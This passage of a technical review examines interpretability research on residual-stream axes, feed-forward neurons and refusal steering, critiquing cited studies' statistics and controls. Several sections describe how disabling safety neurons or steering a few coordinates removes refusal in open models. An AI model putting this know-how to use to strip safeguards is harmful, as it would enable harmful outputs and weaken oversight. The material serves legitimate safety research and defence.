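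*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) studied how a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters uses these output directions. "Off-axis" here means away from the output directions and does not refer to the native axes. At every layer, what attention wrote to the stream was between 75 and 96 degrees from the model's final prediction. For feed-forward blocks, the angle was about 85 degrees for most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. On average, the model's answer became the top-scoring token and stayed there only from layer 9.

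An angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Oskin therefore tested whether the angle matters by turning attention's value vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions. This increased the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. When each token kept its own turned value instead of mixing it with those of other tokens, the turn towards the output directions increased the loss only 1.05 times as much as the random one. This supports Oskin's explanation that attention blends information from different tokens, and that keeping the blend away from the output directions stops it from blurring the prediction.

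Oskin describes the off-axis content as lying in directions that the output matrix discards, but this can only be approximately true. The model has 50,257 token directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so no direction should be perpendicular to all of them, and the off-axis content must still have some effect on the scores.

The choice of axes for this model's intermediate computation seems to be arbitrary. When Oskin inserted a fixed rotation partway through the network before training, 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. Models also adopted a randomly drawn basis when training rewarded them for keeping their activations uncorrelated along its axes. Even after being aligned by their output directions, two ordinary models trained from different seeds represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, the angle expected for unrelated frames.

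This need not contradict the recurring axes that de Varda and colleagues report, because the two comparisons measure different things and a small preference is hard to see in an angle. A direction with a weight of 0.05 on an axis is still 87 degrees from it. Oskin's results also come from a single small architecture, and only five of nine ordinary training runs converged. They are good evidence that a model can work equally well on many different axes, but weaker evidence of how strongly ordinary training favours the native ones.

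Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used the output direction of the token the model is about to predict as a reference. If the next token is "Paris", the reference is the direction for "Paris". Unlike a coordinate, this reference changes from one prediction to the next. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed this direction from the residual stream and sorted what was left by how much it varied between prompts.

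The prediction direction was about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions with the most variation. In models with thousands of coordinates, a random direction would typically be within about a degree of perpendicular to any given axis. The near right angle, which Guda finds striking, therefore does not show that training keeps the prediction direction away from the high-variation ones.

Guda's interventions are more informative. At every step while ten chat models continued a text, Guda scrambled the few directions that vary most between prompts. The output diverged from the original after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with about 23 when Guda scrambled 12 random directions. The model also switched to a different kind of response in 42 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for the random directions. The high-variation directions clearly affect the output. But scrambling them also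 changes the vector more than scrambling random directions does, so the experiment does not show that the effect comes from their relation to the prediction. Guda's phrase "close to the prediction" refers to their rank by variation, and they are perpendicular to the prediction direction by construction.

Oskin and Guda both define their special directions by the model's output. If someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts the weights to match, those directions rotate too, and every angle they measured stays the same. A refusal direction also rotates with the model, so its success as a steering vector is not evidence that any coordinate is special.

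## Neurons inside the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward block multiplies the residual stream by a reading matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outputs, which are the neurons' activations, by a writing matrix. Rotating the stream leaves the activations unchanged if the reading matrix is rotated to match, but rotating the neurons changes the model, because the activation function acts on each number before a later matrix can undo the rotation.

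### Two neurons and a ReLU

ReLU, the simplest common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The table shows ReLU applied to a two-neuron block, first in the native axes and then in the turned axes from the earlier example, which point along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Input | ReLU in the native axes | Input in the turned axes | ReLU in the turned axes | Result turned back |
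|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| (3, −4) | (3, 0) | (−1.4, −4.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two procedures agree only on the first input. For the last input, no later matrix can turn (0, 0) into the correct result, (3, 0), because every matrix maps (0, 0) to itself. The architecture therefore fixes the neurons' axes before training begins.

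Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove which changes of axes a later matrix can undo. For ReLU, these are reorderings of the neurons and positive rescalings of each one. Most current language models use gated blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. Only one of these readings passes through the activation function. Flipping the signs of the other reading and the neuron's output weights leaves the block's output unchanged, so the neuron's sign is arbitrary, but its axis is not.

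Because an axis can be fixed without being interpretable, Godfrey and colleagues also counted how many units in image-recognition networks matched labelled visual concepts. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated the axes away from the native ones. When they trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of its residual blocks, rotation no longer reduced the count. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function there, rotation increased it. These last two networks had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50 on any axes.

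The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their activation function, so the comparison between them is good evidence that the function makes the axes it acts along more interpretable. It also supports the suggestion that activation functions explain why de Varda and colleagues found weaker alignment in language models than in image networks.

### Small circuits of neurons

In a language model, one can ask how many neurons a particular behaviour needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They searched for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour, and measured the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Calling this difference m, they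 define

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the whole model − m with no units)

Faithfulness is measured with units outside the circuit held at their average activation rather than deleted. Completeness uses the same formula, with the circuit held at its average and everything else left running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The most informative comparison is between the neurons' activations and the block's output, which the writing matrix produces from them in the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even though Llama's blocks have 3.5 times as many neurons as outputs. Arora and colleagues found a similar ratio in Gemma-2 2B.

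Neurons also did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders, though the result depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked the units. With integrated gradients, which averages a unit's estimated effect over several intermediate activations, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. With RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when estimating effects, this difference disappeared, and about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers took the final measurements on the original model, so RelP's approximation affected only which neurons they picked.

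Neurons and output coordinates differ in more than the choice of axes. For example, the most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important neurons were spread throughout the model. A stricter control would rotate the neurons' activations after the activation function and search for circuits among the rotated units. The task is also simple, with four sentence templates and one grammatical rule.

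Arora and colleagues tried a harder task with questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling one group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

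These interventions show that some neurons have recognisable content and a matching effect. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their readable descriptions, so the example is weak evidence of how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training for sparse weights

Neurons in ordinary models often respond to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training models in which nearly all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates, which makes the model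 less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

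The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and nine connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Individual residual coordinates also became readable. In one model, coordinate 1249 holds the depth of nested lists, which the model calculates by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

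This training method keeps only a few nonzero weights, so it treats the residual stream's native axes differently from other directions. Rotating the stream would turn a matrix that is mostly zeros into one with hardly any zeros. The method therefore breaks the stream's rotation symmetry far more directly than Adam does, so its readable coordinates are not evidence about ordinary residual streams.

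Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several units, especially in harder tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

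To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. They suggest training sparse counterparts for narrow subjects such as refusal or deception, which would take less work than explaining a whole model.

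### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) also looked for neurons behind safety behaviour, in ordinary dense models, by comparing models before and after safety training. They gave each feed-forward neuron a change score, the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two models on the same responses. Then they ran the model without safety training and, at every token, replaced the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with those of the safety-trained model.

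They report that replacing about 20,000 neurons recovers over 90 percent of the safety performance, as measured by a separate model that scores how harmful a response is. That figure depends on what one counts. On the BeaverTails test set, Gemma's score fell from −8.2 to −12.6, where lower is safer and full safety training gave −13.6. This is 93 percent of the final score but only 81 percent of the improvement. The published scores give these shares of the improvement:

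| Model | Neurons replaced | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% | 71% |

As a baseline, Chen and colleagues replaced the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, which had no effect. The selected neurons matter more than typical ones, but this baseline does not test whether the neurons' axes are special. Even if a vector's entries are random Gaussian draws, the largest 5 percent hold about 28 percent of its squared length, while a random 5 percent hold 5 percent. A fairer comparison would be to rotate the activations, select the directions that changed most, and replace the activations along those directions.

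The training method may also have contributed to the concentration. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns one multiplier for each neuron, so safety training could only rescale individual neurons. They acknowledge that the effect of ordinary training, which changes all the weights, is unknown.

Repeating the training with five random seeds gave sets of safety neurons that overlapped by more than 95 percent. But all the runs for a model started from the same pre-trained weights, so this does not show that independently trained models develop corresponding safety neurons.

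It is also unclear what the neurons represent. When Chen and colleagues checked which words the top safety neurons promote, they found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. About 15,000 of the neurons were also among those that changed most when they trained a model to be helpful. Giving these shared neurons the helpful model's activations made the safe model more helpful but less safe. "Safety neuron" therefore describes a neuron's effect under one intervention, and the same neuron may have other functions. A later version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps the main findings, including that about 5 percent of neurons restore over 90 percent of safety performance.

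Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, report a much smaller share, under 1 percent, but they count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. In Llama 2 7B Chat, 77 percent of the safety neurons they found were in the attention blocks. The argument from the activation function doesn't apply to these, because attention doesn't apply such a function to each unit separately. In Llama models, the encoding of word order ties query and key coordinates into pairs, but one can still rotate each pair within its own plane.

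Zhao and colleagues found that disabling randomly chosen neurons raised the average share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B Chat answered from 4.2 to 6.0 percent, while disabling the same number of safety neurons raised it to 87.2 percent. To defend against attacks, they trained only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. This reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0 percent without lowering its scores on general tests. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a control in which training the same number of random neurons from the same layers consistently worked less well than training safety neurons.

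The neurons also depend on the language of the request. Zhao and colleagues compared five languages and found that the sets for any two typically overlapped by less than 30 percent. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports a small set of neurons that regulates refusal across languages. These findings are compatible, since sets that only partly overlap can still have some neurons common to all of them.

If a safety behaviour depends on a few neurons, damaging those neurons can remove it. Several defences therefore try to spread it across more neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly identifies the neurons that currently dominate refusal and suppresses them during training, so that refusal comes to rely on others. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) combines a similar step with randomly disabling other neurons, to stop refusal from concentrating in a new small group. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large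 Language Models* (2026), four models trained with a related aim withstood the loss of their safety neurons much better than the originals. Removing those neurons also damaged the models' ordinary abilities more than in the originals, which makes such an attack less useful. The concentration of refusal in a few neurons therefore seems to depend on training, and a map of safety neurons may become inaccurate after further training.

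### From neurons to coordinates

These findings about feed-forward neurons do not establish that residual coordinates are meaningful too, though the two are easy to conflate because many papers call both "neurons". De Varda and colleagues introduce their study of residual coordinates with a list of findings about single units that includes feed-forward neurons, but they later stress that the argument from the activation function does not apply to the residual stream.

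The inference fails because rotating the residual stream leaves every neuron's activations unchanged. After a rotation, the circuit for subject-verb agreement still has about 200 neurons and the same safety neurons restore the same behaviour, but every residual coordinate holds a different mixture. Results about neurons are therefore compatible with any choice of axes for the stream, even when researchers use the stream to define safety neurons. For example, *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) selects neurons by how far the vectors they write point along the refusal direction. These vectors rotate together with the refusal direction, so the selection stays the same.

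Neurons could still make some coordinates meaningful. A feed-forward block adds to coordinate j the sum

a₁w₁ⱼ + a₂w₂ⱼ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is its writing weight for that coordinate. If a few terms dominate the sum, the coordinate may inherit the tuning of those neurons, as de Varda and colleagues suggest. This could explain why coordinates recur across models. Theory predicts that networks trained on the same hard task will develop similar single units where an activation function acts on each unit, and the similarity could pass to the coordinates those units write to.

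A coordinate inherits more from individual neurons when a few of them supply much of its input. If the contributions to a coordinate vary independently, its correlation with a neuron is the square root of the share of its variance that the neuron supplies. Suppose a block supplies 5 percent of a coordinate's variance, with the rest coming from the embedding and other blocks, and one neuron supplies 20 percent of the block's contribution. That neuron then supplies 1 percent of the coordinate's variance, and the correlation is 0.1. If 14,336 neurons contributed equally to the block's output, each correlation would be only about 0.002. Inheritance could therefore produce a real but small preference for the native axes, like the one de Varda and colleagues measured.

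They suggest testing whether the coordinates that recur across models get their input from neurons that also recur. Researchers could check this in existing models by comparing how concentrated each coordinate's incoming weights are with how well the coordinate matches its partner in another model. The comparison would have to exclude the outlier dimensions, whose incoming weights can be unusually large for reasons unrelated to meaning.

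## Steering refusal with a subset of coordinates

Experiments that steer only some coordinates of the residual stream provide the most direct evidence on whether refusal occupies particular coordinates. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how many coordinates an arbitrary direction would need.

### Half of the coordinates

Siu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. They ranked each model's coordinates by the size of their entries in the refusal direction and kept the fewest that together hold 95 percent of its squared length, which was 51 to 54 percent of the coordinates. They steered with only those coordinates and used a separate model to judge how many of 512 harmful requests the steered model answered. The share of steering retained is this number divided by the number answered under the complete intervention.

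In a second cut, they changed the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks, rather than the stream at one point, and searched for a small set of blocks that was enough to steer refusal. The table shows the share of steering retained after each cut.

| Model | Coordinates kept | Only coordinates cut | Only blocks cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.9% | 101.5% | 88.3% | 85.7% |
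| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 99.0% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.3% | 100.6% | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 54.3% | 96.8% | 100.5% | 98.6% |

The paper appears to use slightly different baselines for these columns, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the range of 86 to 99 percent in the last column mostly reflects the choice of blocks. Cutting coordinates alone weakens steering very little. Siu and colleagues suggest that cutting the small coordinates can even improve steering by removing noise, but Gemma's 1.5 percent gain is about seven requests out of 512.

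The result about blocks does not depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the stream rotates each block's output without moving any of it to another block. The selected blocks make up 28 to 48 percent of those before the steering point. Steering only the other blocks, which is a reasonable control, had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, but it kept 18 percent of the effect in Mistral and 35 percent in Qwen. A few blocks may well produce most of the refusal direction even if no coordinate is special.

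Siu and colleagues infer that the coordinates form a privileged basis. They argue that the concentration of so much squared length in so few coordinates "would not hold generically for an arbitrary direction".

### What a random direction gives

We can check this claim by calculating what an arbitrary direction does. Draw each entry from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and let t be the size that a fraction p of the entries exceed. On average, those entries hold

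p + 2tφ(t)

of the squared length, where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. For the largest half of the entries, t is 0.674 and φ(t) is 0.318, so they hold 0.5 + 2 × 0.674 × 0.318 = 0.93 of the squared length.

| Largest coordinates kept | Share of squared length in a random direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 55% | 95% |

A random direction therefore also needs only about half of its coordinates to reach 95 percent. The next table compares this baseline with the four refusal directions. The 90 percent figures come from a separate experiment by Siu and colleagues on the smallest coordinates.

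| Direction | Coordinates holding 95% | Coordinates holding 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.9% | 40.1% |

The refusal directions need one to four percentage points fewer coordinates than a random direction. For random vectors with 2,304 to 5,120 entries, as in these models, the 95 percent figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Phi's gap could easily be chance and Mistral's is borderline, but Qwen's and Gemma's are too large to be chance. The refusal direction is thus slightly more concentrated than a random one in at least two of the four models, but this explains little of the headline figure of one half.

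Two of the paper's tables pair Qwen's 53.1 percent of coordinates with a threshold of 95 percent. A third table gives the threshold as 97.5 percent, which the other two suggest is an error. If it were correct, Qwen's 53.1 percent would be notable, because a random direction would need 64 percent of its coordinates to reach that threshold.

The baseline also explains why steering still works with only the selected coordinates. The researchers chose coordinates whose squared entries in the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors add up to 95 percent of the total. An intervention that measures this difference using only those coordinates therefore gets 95 percent of the full value, whichever axes are used, and should work about as well as the original.

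Siu and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the coordinates retain up to half of the steering effect. In a random direction, the largest 10 percent of coordinates by magnitude hold 44 percent of the squared length, so this result is not clearly more concentrated than chance would produce either.

### Reading and writing

"Steering half of the coordinates" can mean two different operations. Removing a direction from a vector involves reading how far the vector points along it, then writing a correction. In the earlier two-coordinate model, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the vector was (4, 7). Reading both coordinates gives 8, and the corrected vector is (−0.8, 0.6). A researcher could instead select only the second coordinate, which holds 64 percent of the direction's squared length.

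If the selection limits which coordinates the intervention reads, it measures 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and subtracts 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which changes both coordinates and gives (0.64, 2.52). If the selection limits which coordinates the intervention changes, it measures 8 but corrects only the second coordinate, which gives (4, 0.6).

In the paper's main text, the intervention reads only half of the coordinates but still changes all of them. According to an appendix on capability tests, however, the formula used throughout changes only half. The first version could at most show that half of the coordinates are enough to detect the harmful signal, whereas the second would show that changing half of them is enough to suppress refusal.

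The baseline is the same in both cases. Writing to only a subset of the coordinates leaves 5 percent of a vector's component along the refusal direction, again regardless of which axes are used.

### Controls that fail in any axes

As a control, Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction at random, selected the same number of its largest coordinates, and steered with those. Averaged over five rotations, this retained only 0.6 to 11.2 percent of the effect, and they conclude that the native coordinates are special.

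But they left the activations unrotated, so the rotated vector was no longer a refusal direction. In the two-coordinate model, turning (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees gives (−0.8, 0.6). The difference between harmful and harmless requests is (3, 4), and its value along the turned direction is −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0, so steering with that direction fails even when it uses both coordinates. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.02 with the refusal direction, so removing it completely would leave over 99.9 percent of the squared difference between harmful and harmless requests.

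Other work confirms that the direction itself matters. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. Replacing one of the plane's two directions with a random one noticeably weakened the effect in most models, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Siu and colleagues' rotation control therefore shows that a random direction does not steer refusal, which would be true whether or not the coordinates were special. Steering with all the coordinates of the rotated direction would have made this clear.

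Another control used only the coordinates with the smallest entries. These were 46 to 60 percent of all coordinates, about as many as in the main experiment, but they retained only 1 to 15 percent of the steering effect. Siu and colleagues take this as evidence that the large coordinates have a special function. However, the small coordinates hold only 5 or 10 percent of the direction's squared length by construction, so they capture only 5 or 10 percent of the harmful signal. The smaller half of any direction's entries would also have little effect for this reason.

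Steering all blocks and coordinates lowered Phi's score on the knowledge test MMLU by 22.4 points, while steering the selected blocks through half of the coordinates lowered it by only 2.0. The comparison omits steering the selected blocks through all of their coordinates, so it can't separate the effect of selecting blocks from that of selecting coordinates. The selection of blocks is the more likely cause of the smaller drop. When steering writes only to the coordinates that hold 95 percent of the correction's squared length, the correction is still √0.95, or 97 percent, as long as the full one, so it should disturb the model almost as much.

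### The heavy tails

The best remaining evidence for special coordinates is the distribution of the refusal direction's entries. Siu and colleagues found that it is roughly Gaussian with a few extreme values. They counted an entry as an outlier if it lay more than 2.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data, which for a Gaussian means more than about four standard deviations from zero. Gemma and Phi each had one outlier, and Qwen had eight.

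A random Gaussian direction with 2,560 coordinates, as many as Qwen's, would have about 0.13 outliers on average, so Qwen's eight are very unlikely to be due to chance. A single outlier is weaker evidence, since 11 to 15 percent of random directions with as many coordinates as Gemma's or Phi's would have at least one. The outlier's size also matters, because a value of 20 standard deviations would be far more surprising than one of 4.5.

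We can estimate how much of the squared length the outliers hold from the earlier comparison with random directions. If we assume that a few coordinates are outliers and the remaining entries are Gaussian, the reported figures imply that the outliers hold 22 to 26 percent in Gemma, about 14 percent in Qwen, and 6 to 7 percent in Phi and Mistral. The 90 and 95 percent thresholds give similar estimates, so the figures fit well with a simple description in which all but a handful of the thousands of coordinates look random.

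These outliers may not carry information about harm. They may coincide with the residual stream's outlier dimensions, where a small relative change in a very large value makes a large difference between averages. For example, a coordinate that averages 300 on harmless requests and 306 on harmful ones contributes 6 to the refusal direction, while an ordinary coordinate might contribute 0.5. That 2 percent change could come from the length or style of the requests. Researchers could test this by excluding the outliers from the intervention and comparing two sets of harmless requests that differ only in style.

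Siu and colleagues also examined what individual blocks write. If refusal had its own coordinates, the relevant blocks should write most strongly to the coordinates where the refusal direction is largest. Instead, large writes appeared throughout the coordinates, in different places for different blocks. Siu and colleagues conclude that each block writes sparsely to its own coordinates and that the sum happens to be sparse too. A simpler explanation is that the sum of many unrelated contributions tends towards a Gaussian pattern, and the refusal direction is close to Gaussian. The test is rough because they averaged each block's output on harmful requests without comparing it with the output on harmless ones.

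### Selecting coordinates by their effect

Ranking coordinates by size ignores how much the rest of the model responds to them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a steering vector to the stream, or subtracted it, and used gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's next-token choice was to each coordinate. They then zeroed the vector's entries for coordinates with low sensitivity. Since the resulting vector changes only the remaining coordinates, it avoids the ambiguity between reading and writing.

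The researchers compared four ways to choose which entries to drop: at random, by smallest entry, by lowest estimated effect (the entry times the gradient), and by lowest gradient. The table shows how much steering each method retained on harmful requests not used to build the vectors. These figures are for vectors computed from a difference of averages, like those of Siu and colleagues.

| Model | Coordinates dropped | Random | Smallest entry | Lowest estimated effect | Lowest gradient |
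|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.7% | 9% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 63% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 32% | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.7% | 15% | 13% | 74% | 95% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of 85 to 96 percent that keeps most of the steering effect. But in Qwen, ranking by size works just as well as ranking by gradient. Ranking by gradient has a modest advantage in the first three rows and a large one only in the last, where nine of Llama's 3,072 coordinates are nearly enough to undo refusal.

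Steering of the model's behaviour remained nearly complete until the researchers had randomly dropped about 40 percent of the vector's coordinates. On average, the remaining 60 percent carries only 60 percent of the vector's effect, whichever axes are used. In Llama, a random sixth of the coordinates retained 77 percent of the steering.

Once a steering vector is strong enough to make a model answer instead of refusing, strengthening it has little further effect. The share of steering that a subset of coordinates retains therefore overstates the share of the signal it retains. A vector that is stronger than it needs to be will look sparse on this measure whichever axes are used.

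### What gradients can find in arbitrary axes

A baseline for this kind of selection must also allow for the search. To a first approximation, a steering vector with entries s₁, s₂, … changes the output by

s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where gᵢ is the gradient at coordinate i. Rotating the axes leaves this sum unchanged but divides it differently among the coordinates. In random axes, the entries and gradients both look Gaussian. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, as most pairs of directions in a large space are, selection would on average retain these shares of the total:

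| Coordinates kept | Selected by entry or gradient alone | Selected by estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 56% | 79% |
| 4% | 24% | 46% |
| 9 of 3,072 | 3% | 10% |

The last column is higher because multiplying two Gaussian numbers gives a distribution with heavier tails than either has. A few coordinates will combine a large entry with a large gradient by chance, and a search will find them whichever axes are used. So keeping 15 percent of the coordinates should preserve most of the effect even in a model whose axes are arbitrary. Llama and Qwen can also lose much of the vector without much change in behaviour, so most of the reductions in the previous table are unremarkable.

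In the published thresholds for Llama, 83.5 percent of coordinates have a sensitivity below 1 on the researchers' scale. A Gaussian distribution with the same share below 1 would have 51.2 percent below 0.5 and 96.3 percent below 1.5, and the reported figures are 51.8 and 96.2 percent. Like the refusal direction, the gradient looks almost random in the native axes, except at the extreme end, where nine coordinates exceed 2.5, compared with about two for a Gaussian.

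### The nine coordinates

The result for the nine coordinates in Llama is harder to explain. Even the nine largest entries of a random direction would account for only about 3 percent of its squared length, and the nine largest entries of the actual vector retained only 13 percent of the steering. Llama's sensitivity to weak steering may explain some of the difference, but the 95 percent retained by the nine coordinates is still striking.

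However, these coordinates do not seem to carry a signal that can both induce and remove refusal. Adding the full vector made Llama refuse 97 percent of harmless requests. The version with nine coordinates made it refuse only 4.5 percent, even though it removed refusal nearly as well as the full vector. Steering with 117 coordinates, or 3.8 percent of the total, worked in both directions.

The asymmetry suggests that the nine coordinates may not represent refusal, and that changing them may disrupt something refusal depends on. This explanation also fits the rise in Llama's perplexity on general text, from 12.0 without steering to 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with the nine coordinates. Steering with a small part of a vector should normally disturb the model less than steering with the whole, unless many other computations depend on these coordinates or the researchers rescaled the shortened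 vector, which they do not mention doing.

A simple control would change the same nine coordinates by the same amounts but with random signs. If this also stopped Llama from refusing, the coordinates would be fragile rather than informative about harm. If only the original signs worked, the case that they carry a refusal signal would be stronger. Either result would concern one vector in one model, since the other two Llama vectors and the vectors for Gemma and Qwen needed more coordinates to keep as much of their effect.

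### Agreement between steering methods

Cheng and colleagues trained two more steering vectors each for Gemma and Llama. They optimized one to make the desired responses more likely and the other to make them more likely than undesired ones. The three vectors for each model point in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 between them. Yet the coordinates that gradient-based selection picks from them overlap more than chance would predict, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ or lower over most of the range. Cheng and colleagues interpret this overlap as convergence on a shared subspace.

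This overlap is real, but the selection method could produce it in any set of axes. The method ranks coordinates by gradient, which depends mainly on how later layers respond, and the researchers applied all three vectors at the same layer of the same model. Suppose two gradient vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and the top 5 percent of coordinates are kept from each. In random axes, the two selections would share nearly a fifth of their coordinates, compared with 5 percent if the gradients were unrelated. With thousands of coordinates, that difference is highly statistically significant.

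Another of their results supports the simpler explanation. They traced each vector's effect through the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of later layers, and found that the important connections overlapped by about 90 percent or more between methods. Connections identified for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of another. The methods evidently rely on the same later computations, which would give them similar gradients. The overlap would remain under any rotation of the residual stream.

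Cheng and colleagues use a chance baseline that assumes the selections are unrelated, so it cannot distinguish overlap caused by a common gradient from overlap caused by special axes. To test for shared coordinates, researchers could rotate the residual stream, repeat the selection, and compare the resulting overlap with the overlap on the native axes.

### A hundred coordinates on other tasks

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered at most 100 coordinates of attention or feed-forward activations and compared this with methods that change whole blocks. They tested the method on commonsense questions, arithmetic, reducing toxic text and matching human preferences, but not on refusal.

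The method selects coordinates by comparing matched pairs of good and bad answers. A coordinate scores highly if its value is nearly always higher, or nearly always lower, for the good answer. On Gemma 2 9B, steering the selected feed-forward coordinates raised average accuracy on five tasks from 78.2 to 84.0 percent, while the best method that steered whole blocks reached 82.1 percent. Steering randomly selected coordinates reached 79.1 percent, so most of the gain depends on the selection.

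In one experiment, Feng and colleagues changed individual coordinates of one attention head in Llama 2 7B, one at a time. The best coordinate raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5 to 74.5 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for the best method of steering whole heads. Other coordinates lowered accuracy. They conclude that steering a whole block, such as a head, mixes helpful and harmful changes. The comparison with whole heads is weak, though, because they chose the best of about 32 coordinates, and its lead of 0.8 points is about one standard error for a test of this size.

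Changing only a few coordinates can still change the model a lot, because a few large changes can move a vector further than a small change to every coordinate. Feng and colleagues multiply each selected value by a factor that depends on a strength setting, and their best settings range from 8 to 100. At a setting of 100, a coordinate that perfectly separates good from bad answers could become 101 times as large.

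Random selection within the native axes is a good test of whether the chosen coordinates matter more than others, but it doesn't test whether native axes are better than rotated ones. If one rotated the value vectors within an attention head, some of the new coordinates would also separate good answers from bad ones, and selecting those might work as well. Feng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

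Small effective subsets exist outside the native axes. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) detected harmful prompts in six model variants using axes ordered by how much ordinary activations vary along them. Detection was best with the first ten axes, about 1 percent of the total, and got worse as more were added. If the stream is rotated so that one axis lies along the refusal direction, steering needs only that one coordinate.

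### Rotating everything together

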